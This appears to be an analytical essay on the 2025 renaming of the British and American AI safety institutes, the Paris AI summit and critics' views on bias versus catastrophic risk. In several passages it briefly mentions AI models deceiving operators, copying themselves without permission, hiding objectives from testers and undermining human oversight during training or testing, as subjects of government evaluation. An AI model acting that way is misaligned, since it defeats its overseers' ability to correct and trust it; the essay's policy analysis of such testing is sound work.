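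Ministers can use the comparison of American and foreign models to see who is ahead and which countries are buying Chinese systems, but a model can be popular and capable without being dangerous. The assessment of adversaries' systems is closer to ordinary security testing. Its targets include backdoors, hidden features that let an outsider get into a system or change how it behaves.

Of the centre's jobs, resisting foreign regulation suits a testing body least. If the centre found a serious fault in an American model, it would give evidence to the foreign regulators whose rules it had orders to oppose. The statement does not explain how the centre should handle this conflict. The work on international standards is easier to defend. At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and proposed a "light-touch model" like the one used in cybersecurity, in which the United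 States sets voluntary standards and other countries follow them.

Paulo Carvao, who writes on AI policy at Harvard, saw the renaming as a change of purpose, from a vision that emphasised "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all" (Carvao, 2025). Most of the centre's six tasks still concern security, so they only partly support his account. His point about accountability is better supported, because none of the tasks requires the centre to publish its results or to consult anyone outside government and industry.

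### What "demonstrable risks" leaves out

In testing for threats to national security, the centre was to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement does not define "demonstrable", but the word ordinarily means that something can be shown, not that it has already been shown. The centre could therefore look for dangers that nobody had yet found, as long as a test could reveal them. The words "such as" also mean that the three listed risks are only examples.

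The phrase tends to exclude slow effects on society that appear only after a model's release, and forecasts about models that do not yet exist, including many of the warnings about superintelligence. There is a good reason to leave these out. A small staff can spend years on speculation, while a test of whether a model helps with a cyber-attack produces a result that others can check. The disadvantage is that a government may not start work on a serious danger until it is close enough to demonstrate.

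Discrimination passes this test because researchers can demonstrate it quite easily, but the same sentence of the mandate excludes it by limiting the evaluations to national security. Loss of control is a more uncertain case. Testers can check whether a current model deceives its operators or copies itself without permission, and a system that escaped its operators could clearly threaten national security. The wording permits such tests, but its three examples do not include loss of control, which ministers in Seoul had named as a severe risk a year before.

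### National security as pretext and as test

Lutnick's statement appears to contradict itself, because he condemned limits imposed in the name of national security and then made national security the centre's test of which risks matter. If officials had abused the term before, they could do so again.

His defenders can reply that the two parts of the statement are consistent, because he objected only to the false use of national security. A chemical weapon threatens a nation in a way that an unwelcome opinion does not, and officials must produce evidence of a risk before they can call it "demonstrable". The centre also relies on voluntary agreements, so a finding of risk does not automatically restrict anyone.

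The reply would be stronger if Lutnick had given an example of the abuse. His statement names no standard that censored anyone and no innovator the institute had stopped. It also gives no procedure for telling real threats from pretended ones, which leaves the decision to officials. "Malign foreign influence" is an especially vague term, and a future administration could apply it to much political speech.

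The administration may have objected less to what the institute had done than to what could follow. The Action Plan says Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This worry is reasonable, since legislators can turn voluntary guidance into law. But it concerns a future harm that nobody has demonstrated, so it would not meet the standard that Lutnick set for the centre.

### The Action Plan's instructions to NIST

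The Action Plan of 23 July 2025 gave NIST and the centre far more detailed instructions than the June statement. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stressed that the plan's main ideas were proposals, limited to what federal agencies can do under their existing powers. NIST has nevertheless treated the plan as a mandate.

On security, the plan extends the June list. The centre was to lead evaluations of whether frontier models pose cyber risks or could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It was also to work with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output), on controlling AI systems and on making them resistant to deliberate attack. Officials admitted in the plan that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood".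 They were concerned that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, but research into controlling a model is useful whatever the motive.

The treatment of information is less consistent. Under AGORA's text, the centre was to study Chinese models for censorship and for alignment with the Communist Party's talking points, and publish evaluations where appropriate. Federal agencies were to buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Both instructions require officials to judge political content, which Vance had objected to when the subject was misinformation. The administration could answer that a Chinese model may bring a foreign state's censorship to American users, and that a government may choose what it buys. These distinctions are fair, but they justify a narrower test of political content, so officials would still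 be judging it.

The plan also called for an assessment of AI's effects on work, which the June statement did not mention. Vance had said in Paris that AI "is not going to replace human beings". Five months later the administration told the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Commerce Department to study job creation, displacement and wages using data they already collect. The Labor Department was to establish an AI Workforce Research Hub, which would publish regular analyses and prepare for several possible levels of impact. On paper, this is a firmer commitment than France's proposed network of employment observatories, because it names the agencies responsible.

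### Three subjects to remove from the risk framework

The plan instructed NIST to revise its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework by taking out every mention of misinformation, of diversity, equity and inclusion, and of climate change. The framework's existing text does not match this list very well.

- **Misinformation:** CSET pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention either misinformation or disinformation, so there may be nothing to remove.
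- **Diversity, equity and inclusion:** NIST asks organisations to give priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when they map, measure and manage AI risks. This passage is about the people who assess a system rather than the system's effects on the public.
- **Climate change:** The executive summary of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) refers to risks to "the environment, and the planet" and to sustainability, but does not use the words "climate change".

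The plan does not mention fairness or harmful bias, which the framework treats separately. According to the framework's executive summary, a trustworthy system is "fair with their harmful biases managed", as well as safe, secure and respectful of privacy. NIST could follow the instruction literally, leaving that passage alone and making only small changes, or it could read "equity" broadly and remove much of the guidance on discrimination. In August 2026, NIST still described the revision as in progress, so it is not yet clear which reading it has chosen.

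Some of the organisations that use the framework have asked the government to leave most of it unchanged. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) describes a letter to the Commerce Department from the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations. They called the framework "the cornerstone of trustworthy AI development" and valued it for being flexible and voluntary. This counts against the view that such standards hold innovators back. Vance might reply that the letter proves his point about incumbents, since its signatories stressed that some companies had already invested heavily in following the framework. But a voluntary guide gives those companies little protection from competitors that ignore it.

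### The consortium's new name

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium, a name officials had already used in the Action Plan. The consortium had grown to more than 280 organisations, and NIST invited others to join. It would continue some of its earlier work but focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of American AI.

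Several of its six task groups still deal with risk. One helps to build a tool kit for assessing AI's risks and impacts. Another studies chemical and biological security, and NIST said it was "restarting" this group, which suggests that the work had lapsed. Others work on open questions in evaluation science, draft testing standards, and templates for documenting models and data.

The most surprising group, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, will work with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on problems that include misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. NIST announced this work ten months after the White House told it to remove misinformation from its risk framework. The purpose is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. The announcement covers the security risk of an analyst relying on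 a false answer, but not the societal risk of a voter doing so.

Both bodies have since changed their names again. Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls the two bodies the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NIST SI Consortium. By then the consortium also had a task group on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its members commented on ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act without instruction and undermine human oversight during training or testing. The centre and two security agencies published the practices in October 2026.

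## The British case: security was always the work

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. His department issued a press release the same day. Ten days later he made a written statement to Parliament and wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology. Across these four documents, he argued that the institute had always worked on security and that the new name simply described it better.

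### Trust as a condition of growth

Kyle began his speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, with the economy. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and said AI could end a decade of slow growth. But he thought this would happen only if the government dealt with the risks, because businesses will not use a technology they distrust. Vance had talked in Paris about the drawbacks of caution, whereas Kyle argued that testing helps people to adopt AI. He assured companies that testing was not "a barrier to market access".

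The plans for growth came from the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of 13 January 2025, which Kyle had commissioned from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford soon after Labour won the 2024 election. Clifford (2025) recommended expanding public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030, creating special zones for data centres and using AI much more widely in public services. He judged that the risks of investing too little "seem much greater" than those of investing too much.

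Jackson (2025) wrote in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that the plan made little mention of safety. Safety does take up a small part of it, but Clifford devoted one recommendation to maintaining and expanding the institute's research on model evaluations, foundational safety and "societal resilience". The UK government's response, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), accepted this and added that ministers intended to make the institute a statutory body. They had not done so by February, so Kyle could change its remit without a vote in Parliament.

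On the day of the Munich speech, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) a day earlier. The government and the company planned to explore AI tools that would help people find public information and services, and to use Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to study AI's role in the economy. Anthropic would also continue its research with the institute on the capabilities and security risks of AI. The agreement is not legally binding, but Anthropic later reported that Kyle's department had chosen it to help build an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK, starting with advice for jobseekers.

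The agreement is an example of what Kyle meant by security and innovation going together, since one company would supply a public service and have its models tested. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the department that oversees the institute would find it awkward to publish a damaging result about a company whose assistant it was promoting. There is no evidence that this conflict has influenced a test, but the institute's independence matters more as ministers sign more such agreements.

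Some members of Parliament still thought that growth had replaced safety. In March 2026, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, complained that ministers had "conspicuously rebranded" the institute while shifting their language from safety to growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### Why the gravest risks count as security

Kyle then equated the most serious risks with security threats. He said that state-sponsored hackers were already using AI to write malicious code, and that criminals had stolen $25 million by impersonating bank officials on a video call. He also cited the institute's own findings that in 2024 models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and that testers could get round the safeguards of every model they had examined.

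These results are good grounds for concern about misuse, although answering difficult questions is not the same as helping someone make a weapon, which also takes materials and laboratory skill. The results do not show that security risks are graver than other risks, because none of the four documents compares them with other harms, such as those from biased decisions in public services.

The meaning of "security" had also changed. In the institute's founding paper of 2023, AI security meant protecting AI systems from attackers. Kyle used it to mean protecting the country and its citizens from AI, which covers much of what officials had previously called safety. Even this broader meaning doesn't fully explain his choice of subjects. He included fraud, which usually harms individuals rather than the nation, as unfair decisions about loans or benefits do. The involvement of a criminal doesn't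 explain the choice either, because he also included loss of control, which need not involve one.

### What Kyle added

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on "a range of crime and security issues". Its subjects included the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle said that reports of such material found online by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had quadrupled in a year. The government had already announced plans to outlaw possession of AI tools optimised to produce it. AISI later described ways to combat this material as an "emerging area" that it was exploring.

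Kyle also announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research body, to assess how far frontier models can help with science that has both peaceful and harmful uses. It is unclear how much of this was new. In Munich he said the two bodies "will collaborate", but ten days later he wrote to Onwurah that they were already doing so (Kyle, 2025).

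Finally, he instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". Open models, which others can download and run themselves, had been in scope since 2023, so only the explicit instruction about country of origin was new. Chinese models were its most likely targets. Kyle mentioned DeepSeek in his speech, and two days earlier a member of the House of Lords had asked the government about the danger it posed to national security. Vallance (2025), in *National Security*, replied for the government that the institute tests advanced systems wherever they come from, but he gave no finding about DeepSeek.

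Kyle said the government could not discuss the results of these tests publicly but would share them with allies. Secrecy is sensible if a result shows how to get dangerous help from a model. In 2023, however, officials had planned to share the institute's findings with the public where appropriate. Kyle's economic argument depends on trust, and unpublished results do little to give a hospital or a bank confidence in a model.

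### Why bias and speech belonged elsewhere

Kyle told the Munich conference that the institute's staff were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He said they were scientists, not politicians. He also said, without citing a survey, that the change matched what most people would expect of such an institute.

The argument for this is reasonable. Statisticians define a fair decision in several ways, and a system often cannot satisfy every definition at once. For example, a lender may have to choose between treating applicants with the same credit score alike and making mistakes at the same rate for each ethnic group. This choice is political, and a small technical body that makes it could lose the confidence of ministers or of the companies that give it access to their models.

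But testers can measure bias without choosing a definition of it, by reporting how a model performs under each definition and letting others decide which one matters. Parliament has also made part of that choice already, because the Equality Act 2010 defines unlawful discrimination. Testing for weapons risks requires similar judgements. The institute's chemists must decide which answers are dangerous enough to count as help with a weapon, and people don't generally treat that as a political decision.

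Kyle wrote to Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias through programmes such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which backs new technical and social remedies for unfair systems, and through its work on AI assurance, which means checking that a system works as its makers claim. Splitting the work this way is legitimate as long as the other programmes can do what the institute was going to do.

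The documents leave some doubt about that. Neither the letter nor the statement commits these programmes to testing frontier models or mentions the privileged access that developers give to the institute. Clifford had also proposed to support the assurance industry partly by expanding a grants programme run by the institute itself. Kyle's letter presents freedom of speech as one of the matters the department was handling, but the programmes he described concern fairness and safe adoption.

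### The remit of 2023 beside the texts of 2025

The table below compares the founding paper's four priorities with the speech, the press release, the ministerial statement and the letter. "Not mentioned" means that none of those four documents includes the item as something for the institute to study.

| Priority in 2023 | Item | Status in 2025 | What the texts of 2025 contain |
|---|---|---|---|
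| Dual-use capabilities | Cyber-crime | Kept | Cyber-attacks, in all four |
| Dual-use capabilities | Biological or chemical science, and the acquisition of weapons | Kept | Chemical and biological weapons, in all four |
| Dual-use capabilities | Human persuasion | Not mentioned | Nothing |
| Dual-use capabilities | Large-scale disinformation campaigns | Not mentioned | Nothing explicit, though "freedom of speech" may cover it |
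| Societal impacts | Psychological impacts | Not mentioned | Nothing |
| Societal impacts | Privacy harms | Not mentioned | Nothing |
| Societal impacts | Manipulation and persuasion | Not mentioned | Nothing |
| Societal impacts | Biased outputs and reasoning | Excluded | Bias, in all four |
| Societal impacts | Systemic discrimination | Excluded | Discrimination, in the speech and the statement; the letter assigns it to another programme |
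| Societal impacts | Democracy and trust in institutions | Not mentioned | General promises to defend democracy, but nothing to test |
| System safety and security | Limits of safeguards, and remedies | Kept | Test results and work with companies, in the speech |
| System safety and security | Insecure model weights | Not mentioned | Nothing |
| Loss of control | Deceiving operators, replicating and adapting to intervention | Kept in general terms | The loss of human control, in the speech; risks from "the models themselves", in the speech, statement and letter |
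| Loss of control | Use of AI to create more powerful AI | Not mentioned | Nothing |
| Not among the four | Fraud and child sexual abuse | Added | Both, in all four |
| Not among the four | Models from any country | Added | An explicit instruction, in the speech, statement and letter |
| Not among the four | Freedom of speech | Excluded | In all four |

Kyle kept none of the six items under societal impacts. He excluded two and did not mention the other four. The omitted items were not clearly ruled out, because he introduced his lists of risks with "such as" or "like" and may not have meant them to be complete. The institute could still have studied persuasion, for instance, as a tool for fraudsters or hostile states. A study of biased decisions about job applicants would have been harder to justify.

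Freedom of speech is an odd thing to exclude, since it was never one of the four priorities. The closest subjects in the founding paper are disinformation and persuasion. Kyle may have meant that the institute would stop studying these, or only that its staff would not judge which opinions a model should express. The four documents do not make clear which he meant. ITIF (2025), a think tank on technology policy, understood the announcement to cover disinformation as well as bias.

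### Loss of control stayed in

The press release does not mention loss of control, and some early reports took this to mean that the government had dropped the issue. Before the speech, Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on the "potential for AI running amok".

Kyle's speech contradicts this. He said that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". He warned that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He was thinking particularly of artificial general intelligence, usually defined as a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In his letter to Onwurah, he cited the International AI Safety Report led by Bengio, which warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people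 who misuse them. He admitted that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but said the country must not ignore them.

This differs from the Paris statement, which does not mention the subject, and from the three examples of "demonstrable" risk that Lutnick gave his centre in June. Kyle gave it less prominence than misuse. The letter opens with weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and the models themselves come up only at the end, among the risks of "tomorrow". The government still included it in October 2025, when Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered a parliamentary question by listing "risks from autonomous systems" together with cyber, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse. She did not mention bias or any other societal harm.

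### The claim that the work "won't change"

The official account is hardest to defend in the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It quotes Kyle as promising that the institute's work "won't change", but two paragraphs earlier his department says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* pointed out the conflict at once, and noted that the institute's remit still included the wider effects of AI on society.

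The same release is also inconsistent about whether the focus on security was new. Officials wrote that national security and protection from crime would become "founding principles" of the British approach "from today". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security". If Hogarth was right, officials were presenting an existing policy as new.

The government's wording shifted over the next ten days. In his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He added that its work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. This describes the past and leaves room for a little work on bias. But in the letter he signed the same day, he returned to the future tense and wrote that the institute "will not focus on" these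 issues.

Kyle's best defence is that the institute had done little work on bias, so he changed its formal remit far more than its daily work. ITIF, which thought the renaming achieved little, agreed that the focus "has always been primarily on extreme risks". The founding paper gives this some support, since it repeats Sunak's argument that testing for threats to national security is a job for governments. So does AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, from November 2024. It gives three examples of risks to measure, none of which is bias: cyber-attacks, resistance to human control, and the persuasion and manipulation of populations.

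But persuasion is, and it does not appear in any of Kyle's four documents. Meyer also found that the institute had invited grant applications for research on the manipulation of public opinion and on AI systems that might reinforce social biases in transport or the emergency services. PublicTechnology's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’* reported that the government repeated Sunak's promise to examine social harms when it launched the institute in 2023. Security can therefore fairly be called the institute's main work before 2025, but not its only work, because ministers had formally promised more and staff had begun to act on the promise.

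### Was the name chosen to please Washington?

Many journalists saw the new name as a gesture to the Trump administration. Axios (2025), which reported the plan a day early, linked it to Vance's speech in Paris. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) described Britain as reshaping its policy "to better align with the US", and Meyer wrote of Britain "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Axios and Bloomberg Law both quoted Kyle calling AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress", a line close to Vance's own. Kyle's line does not appear in the press release on the government's website.

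The timing gives this reading some support. On 13 January, a week before Trump took office, the government agreed to expand the institute's research on societal resilience. It was still called the AI Safety Institute. By 14 February, three days after Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, the government had removed "safety" from the institute's name and bias from its remit. Clifford did not define societal resilience, and it need not include bias, but ministers had not indicated in January that they wanted a narrower institute.

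The wording also suggests that the minister may have wanted to assure Washington that British scientists would not police what American chatbots say. Speech and bias were two of Vance's main complaints about AI policy. Freedom of speech had not been a priority of the institute, so the minister had little reason to mention it if he only wanted to explain a focus on weapons and cyber-attacks.

Other evidence points to domestic motives. The government had commissioned its growth plan in the summer of 2024, before Trump's election, and the institute's security work began even earlier. Britain also renamed its institute almost four months before the Commerce Department renamed the American one, so it was not copying that decision. Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously, but he kept loss of control in the institute's remit and insisted on testing all models, including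 American ones.

Kyle's four documents do not address the suspicion that he wanted to please the Trump administration. Their explanation for the name is that it fits the work, which could be true even if ministers also hoped Washington would like it.

Onwurah raised the same suspicion about a bill that would require companies to keep their voluntary promises to submit frontier models for government testing. Kyle had said in November 2024 that he would bring it in within a year. It had not appeared by March 2025, and Onwurah said her committee had asked Vallance, the science minister, whether the delay was a response to Vance's and Elon Musk's criticism of Europe's approach. The delay is weak evidence of the motive for the new name, since governments delay bills for many reasons.

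Whatever the motive, the change made cooperation with Washington easier to describe. A later agreement between the two governments, published by the White House as a *Memorandum of Understanding*, gave the renamed institutes a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The governments planned to exchange staff, develop standards and improve their understanding of the most advanced models. The agreement doesn't require either government to share the other's views on bias or free speech, but British ministers had already removed the part of the remit most likely to cause an argument.

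## The critics: everyday harms dropped, gravest risks sidelined

Governments drew criticism from opposite sides for their Paris statement in February 2025. *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) collected experts' reactions for Euronews. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute thought the statement did not deal adequately with "real-world risks and harms". Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, complained that it did not address security threats.

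The Ada Lovelace Institute and the fact-checking charity Full Fact raised concerns like Leslie's when Britain renamed its institute that Friday. Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held views closer to Tegmark's. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, raised a separate objection to the British institute's work with the Ministry of Defence.

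Restoring the old names would not have satisfied all of these critics. A testing body with limited staff has to choose between studying biased decisions and loss of control, and AI Now regards much of the talk about catastrophe as speculation.

### Harms that people already suffer

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the new British remit had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias. In comments to Meyer, he described the harms from bias, discrimination and privacy as "well-established". His argument doesn't depend on forecasts about future models, because biased systems have already hurt people. He pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain.

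One of the best-documented cases is COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) summarises the research on it. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged as high-risk. Another study found the tool only marginally better at predicting reoffending than untrained volunteers. Defendants could not inspect it because the company treated its method as a trade secret.

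COMPAS shows that bias in public services does real damage, but it is a simple statistical model, and an institute that tests the most capable general-purpose models would probably never have examined it. Rost thinks mandatory disclosure and a right to challenge the result would solve most of the problem. Birtwistle's case therefore also depends on similar faults appearing in frontier models once public bodies rely on them. This is plausible, since the British government was already planning to try Claude in public services, and a fault in one model would affect every service built on it.

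There is also a technical reason to test for bias. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, count bias among the properties that testers can establish from a model's answers alone. Such tests cannot rule out a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one gives the same answers as a model without one. If they are right, Kyle excluded a subject on which his scientists could have given unusually clear answers once someone had chosen a measure of bias.

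Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at Full Fact, told UKTN (2025), a British technology news site, that it was "simply incorrect" to leave transparency and bias out of the task of making AI safe. If the government stopped looking at the data that companies use to train their models, he said, it risked "outsourcing those critical decisions to the most powerful internet platforms". This is a good reply to Kyle's argument that scientists should not decide what counts as bias. A company makes that decision whenever it selects its training data, and if officials don't examine the data, the company decides in private. Dudfield's request was in line with the institute's original plans, since its founding paper had proposed research into tools for finding bias in training data.

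Birtwistle also warned of a "real risk" that inaction on bias would turn public opinion against AI. Kyle had argued that growth depends on trust, and Birtwistle used much the same premise to defend the work Kyle was excluding. This argument is weaker than his argument from existing harms, because after a scandal over one department's software, people may blame the department rather than AI in general. Opinion surveys from before and after such a scandal would be better evidence than the scandal itself.

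Kyle's department told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities" for the institute. It said the government would continue to tackle bias by supporting "market innovation and regulators". Meyer had asked who would now monitor bias but received no reply before his article appeared. The department named no regulator, test or budget in its answer to UKTN, so the answer does little to settle Birtwistle's doubt about whether a plan still existed.

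The Paris summit had not reassured people with these concerns either. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, told Davies that the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights. She was more hopeful about the observatory for AI's energy use.

### Paris and the risk of catastrophe

Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report in Paris on 6 February, four days before the leaders met. According to The Sun Malaysia, he said that "proof is steadily appearing" of further risks such as biological attacks and cyber-attacks, and that he feared a loss of control in the longer term. *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (Axios, 2025) quotes his post on X after the summit, in which he wrote that, given the science, world leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously, and that "The summit missed this opportunity."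 OpenAI executives told Axios that, in private meetings, government leaders had been more interested in getting data centres built than in safety.

Amodei gave the most detailed version of this criticism in a statement Anthropic published. He expected AI systems to resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he thought this would happen "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly by 2030. Governments met about once a year and had just used one meeting for other topics. If he was right, they had only a few more meetings in which to prepare.

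He asked governments to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans and make it easier to measure the risks from cyber-attacks, weapons and autonomous systems, including through outside evaluators. He also wanted them to monitor AI's effects on work, with far greater resources than a company has. He agreed with the French organisers on that last point, but his wish for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states was close to Vance's position. That wish is hard to combine with caution if staying ahead means building faster.

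Vance's question about incumbents also applies to Amodei. Anthropic described its safety plan as the first of its kind, so a rule making such plans compulsory would probably burden Anthropic less than its competitors. But Bengio, a university professor with no model to sell, judged the summit much as Amodei did.

Some of the criticism doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accused the organisers of ignoring what earlier summits had promised. The Paris statement contains none of the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had planned to define by then. A government that doubts superintelligence is near can still accept that it should finish work it has promised. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* similarly called France "dangerously wrong to dismiss" the 298-page International AI Safety Report, which more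 than 30 countries, including France, had supported.

According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute went further and urged countries not to sign the statement. Tegmark then claimed that countries had refused because the text was weak. His explanation partly fits Britain's stated reason, but not the American objections.

France could have added its own subjects without sidelining the old ones. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a paper looking ahead to the Paris meeting, recommends that the summits keep their focus on advanced AI "either as a unique theme or through a core track". Host countries could then lead wider discussions of the public interest. France had a track on trust, but the organisers' description of it left out loss of control.

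Tasioulas and colleagues, however, welcomed the change of subject. They argued that AI which benefits workers requires competition policy, labour protections and strong unions, and they wanted governments to stop using "AI safety" as the overarching heading for regulation. They thought the missed opportunity was that democracies failed to agree on a shared approach to regulating AI. Their criticism and Amodei's can both be right, because a government can regulate employers and test frontier models at the same time, although it cannot make both the main business of a two-day summit.

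### The tie with defence

On the day Britain renamed its AI institute, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at AI Now, issued a statement about the British institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the risks of using frontier AI in defence. She pointed out that such models have security weaknesses and that adversaries may be able to extract sensitive data from them. But she feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear these systems for use before they were ready. She argued that evaluation had to be independent and "insulated from industry partnerships".

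The strongest form of this argument concerns conflicts of interest. A defence ministry that wants to use AI and the company that sells it both have reason to hope for a favourable test result. A testing body that works closely with both has no partner that would gain from an unfavourable one. Kyle had described the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess how far models can help with science that has harmful uses. That is different from approving a model for military work, and Khlaaf's statement does not show that the institute had agreed to give such approval.

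Two months later, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) set out the technical side of the objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that AI developers have changed what "safety" means. In nuclear power and aviation, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate. Engineers then have to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system stays within that limit when used in a particular setting. Under one common scale, a protective system at the most demanding level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

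Testers of a general-purpose model instead give it a range of tasks and report what it can do. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with aviation, where authorities certify each aircraft design against requirements for that type of aircraft, and no test covers vehicles in general. A commander can therefore learn very little from a model's score on general puzzles about whether it will identify targets reliably. Khlaaf and Myers West count the British institute and a US Defense Department task force on generative AI among the bodies that take the general approach.

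This is a strong argument against buying a military system on the basis of a general test, but a much weaker one against the institute's own tests for misuse. To find out whether a model would help a terrorist with a chemical weapon, testers need to know what it can do, and they have no specification of the terrorist's plans to test against. The institute said in 2023 that it would not declare any system safe, but there is still a danger that a ministry will treat the absence of an alarming result as approval.

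Khlaaf and Myers West disagree with Bengio and Amodei as well as with ministers. They argue that AI developers use "speculative" existential risks and fear of an arms race with China to justify weaker safety standards and faster military adoption. Amodei's statement does combine a warning of catastrophe with a call for democracies to lead, but he also asked for more measurement by outsiders, which would make it harder to adopt a faulty system without anyone noticing.

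*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) extends the worry about security from testing to law. It argues that policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because they make an ordinary policy choice look like a question of survival. The paper cites submissions on the American Action Plan in which OpenAI, Google and Amazon appealed to national security. In Britain, however, Kyle used security as a reason for testing. Appeals to security can support more scrutiny or less, depending on whether ministers fear the technology more than falling behind.

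### Do the changes amount to one retreat?

Several scholars have treated the events of 2025 as a single movement away from safety. In *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the human rights lawyer Rachovitsa (2025) describes a "sharp turn" in which Britain aligned itself with new American priorities. She notes that the British institute removed references to "societal impacts", "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability" from its public materials. She also reports that Britain and the United States proposed a new name for the international network of institutes, but the other members rejected it. The United States then stayed out of the network's second and third joint tests.

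These are useful observations, but her conclusion that both bodies "now focus only on security risks" is too strong. She defines AI security as the protection of AI systems from outside threats and malicious actors. By that definition, testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon isn't security work, yet both governments kept doing it. She also says that "societal resilience" replaced "societal impacts", but the new phrase wasn't simply a product of the renaming, since Clifford had used it in January 2025, when the body was still a safety institute. Britain also later co-led the two joint tests that the United States missed.

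Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, discusses the summits alongside a change in how technology leaders talk about AI. He analysed 14 texts from 2017 to 2025 and found that five of the seven authors had come to express more faith in technology as the answer to social problems. In his account, the Seoul summit foreshadowed the new mood and Paris "solidified a shift in global consensus". "Consensus" seems too strong, since Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement.

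Seth and Sankarapu are more careful. They list the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes and the change in summit titles, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi in 2026, as signs of an institutional retreat. But they concede that "each shift has an independent cause" and claim only that the shifts all move away from pre-release testing for catastrophic risk as the main public theme.

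The concession weakens the idea of a single retreat but doesn't disprove it, because separate decisions can still add up to a trend. Their causes may also be less independent than Seth and Sankarapu allow. Pérez-Urbina lists pressures that all three governments faced, including competition with China and a surge in investment, which passed $100 billion in 2024. He also lists Trump's election, but the French summit's title predates it. The summit titles are poor evidence about governments in general, since a different country hosted each meeting.

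A more serious difficulty is that the three governments did not all move away from the same subjects. The Paris statement left out weapons and cyber-attacks, which Kyle and Lutnick put at the centre of their institutes' work. The British change in particular is hard to describe as a retreat from catastrophic risk, because Kyle excluded everyday harm. The documents better support a narrower claim, that all three governments gave less explicit attention to bias and none gave loss of control the prominence it had in Seoul.

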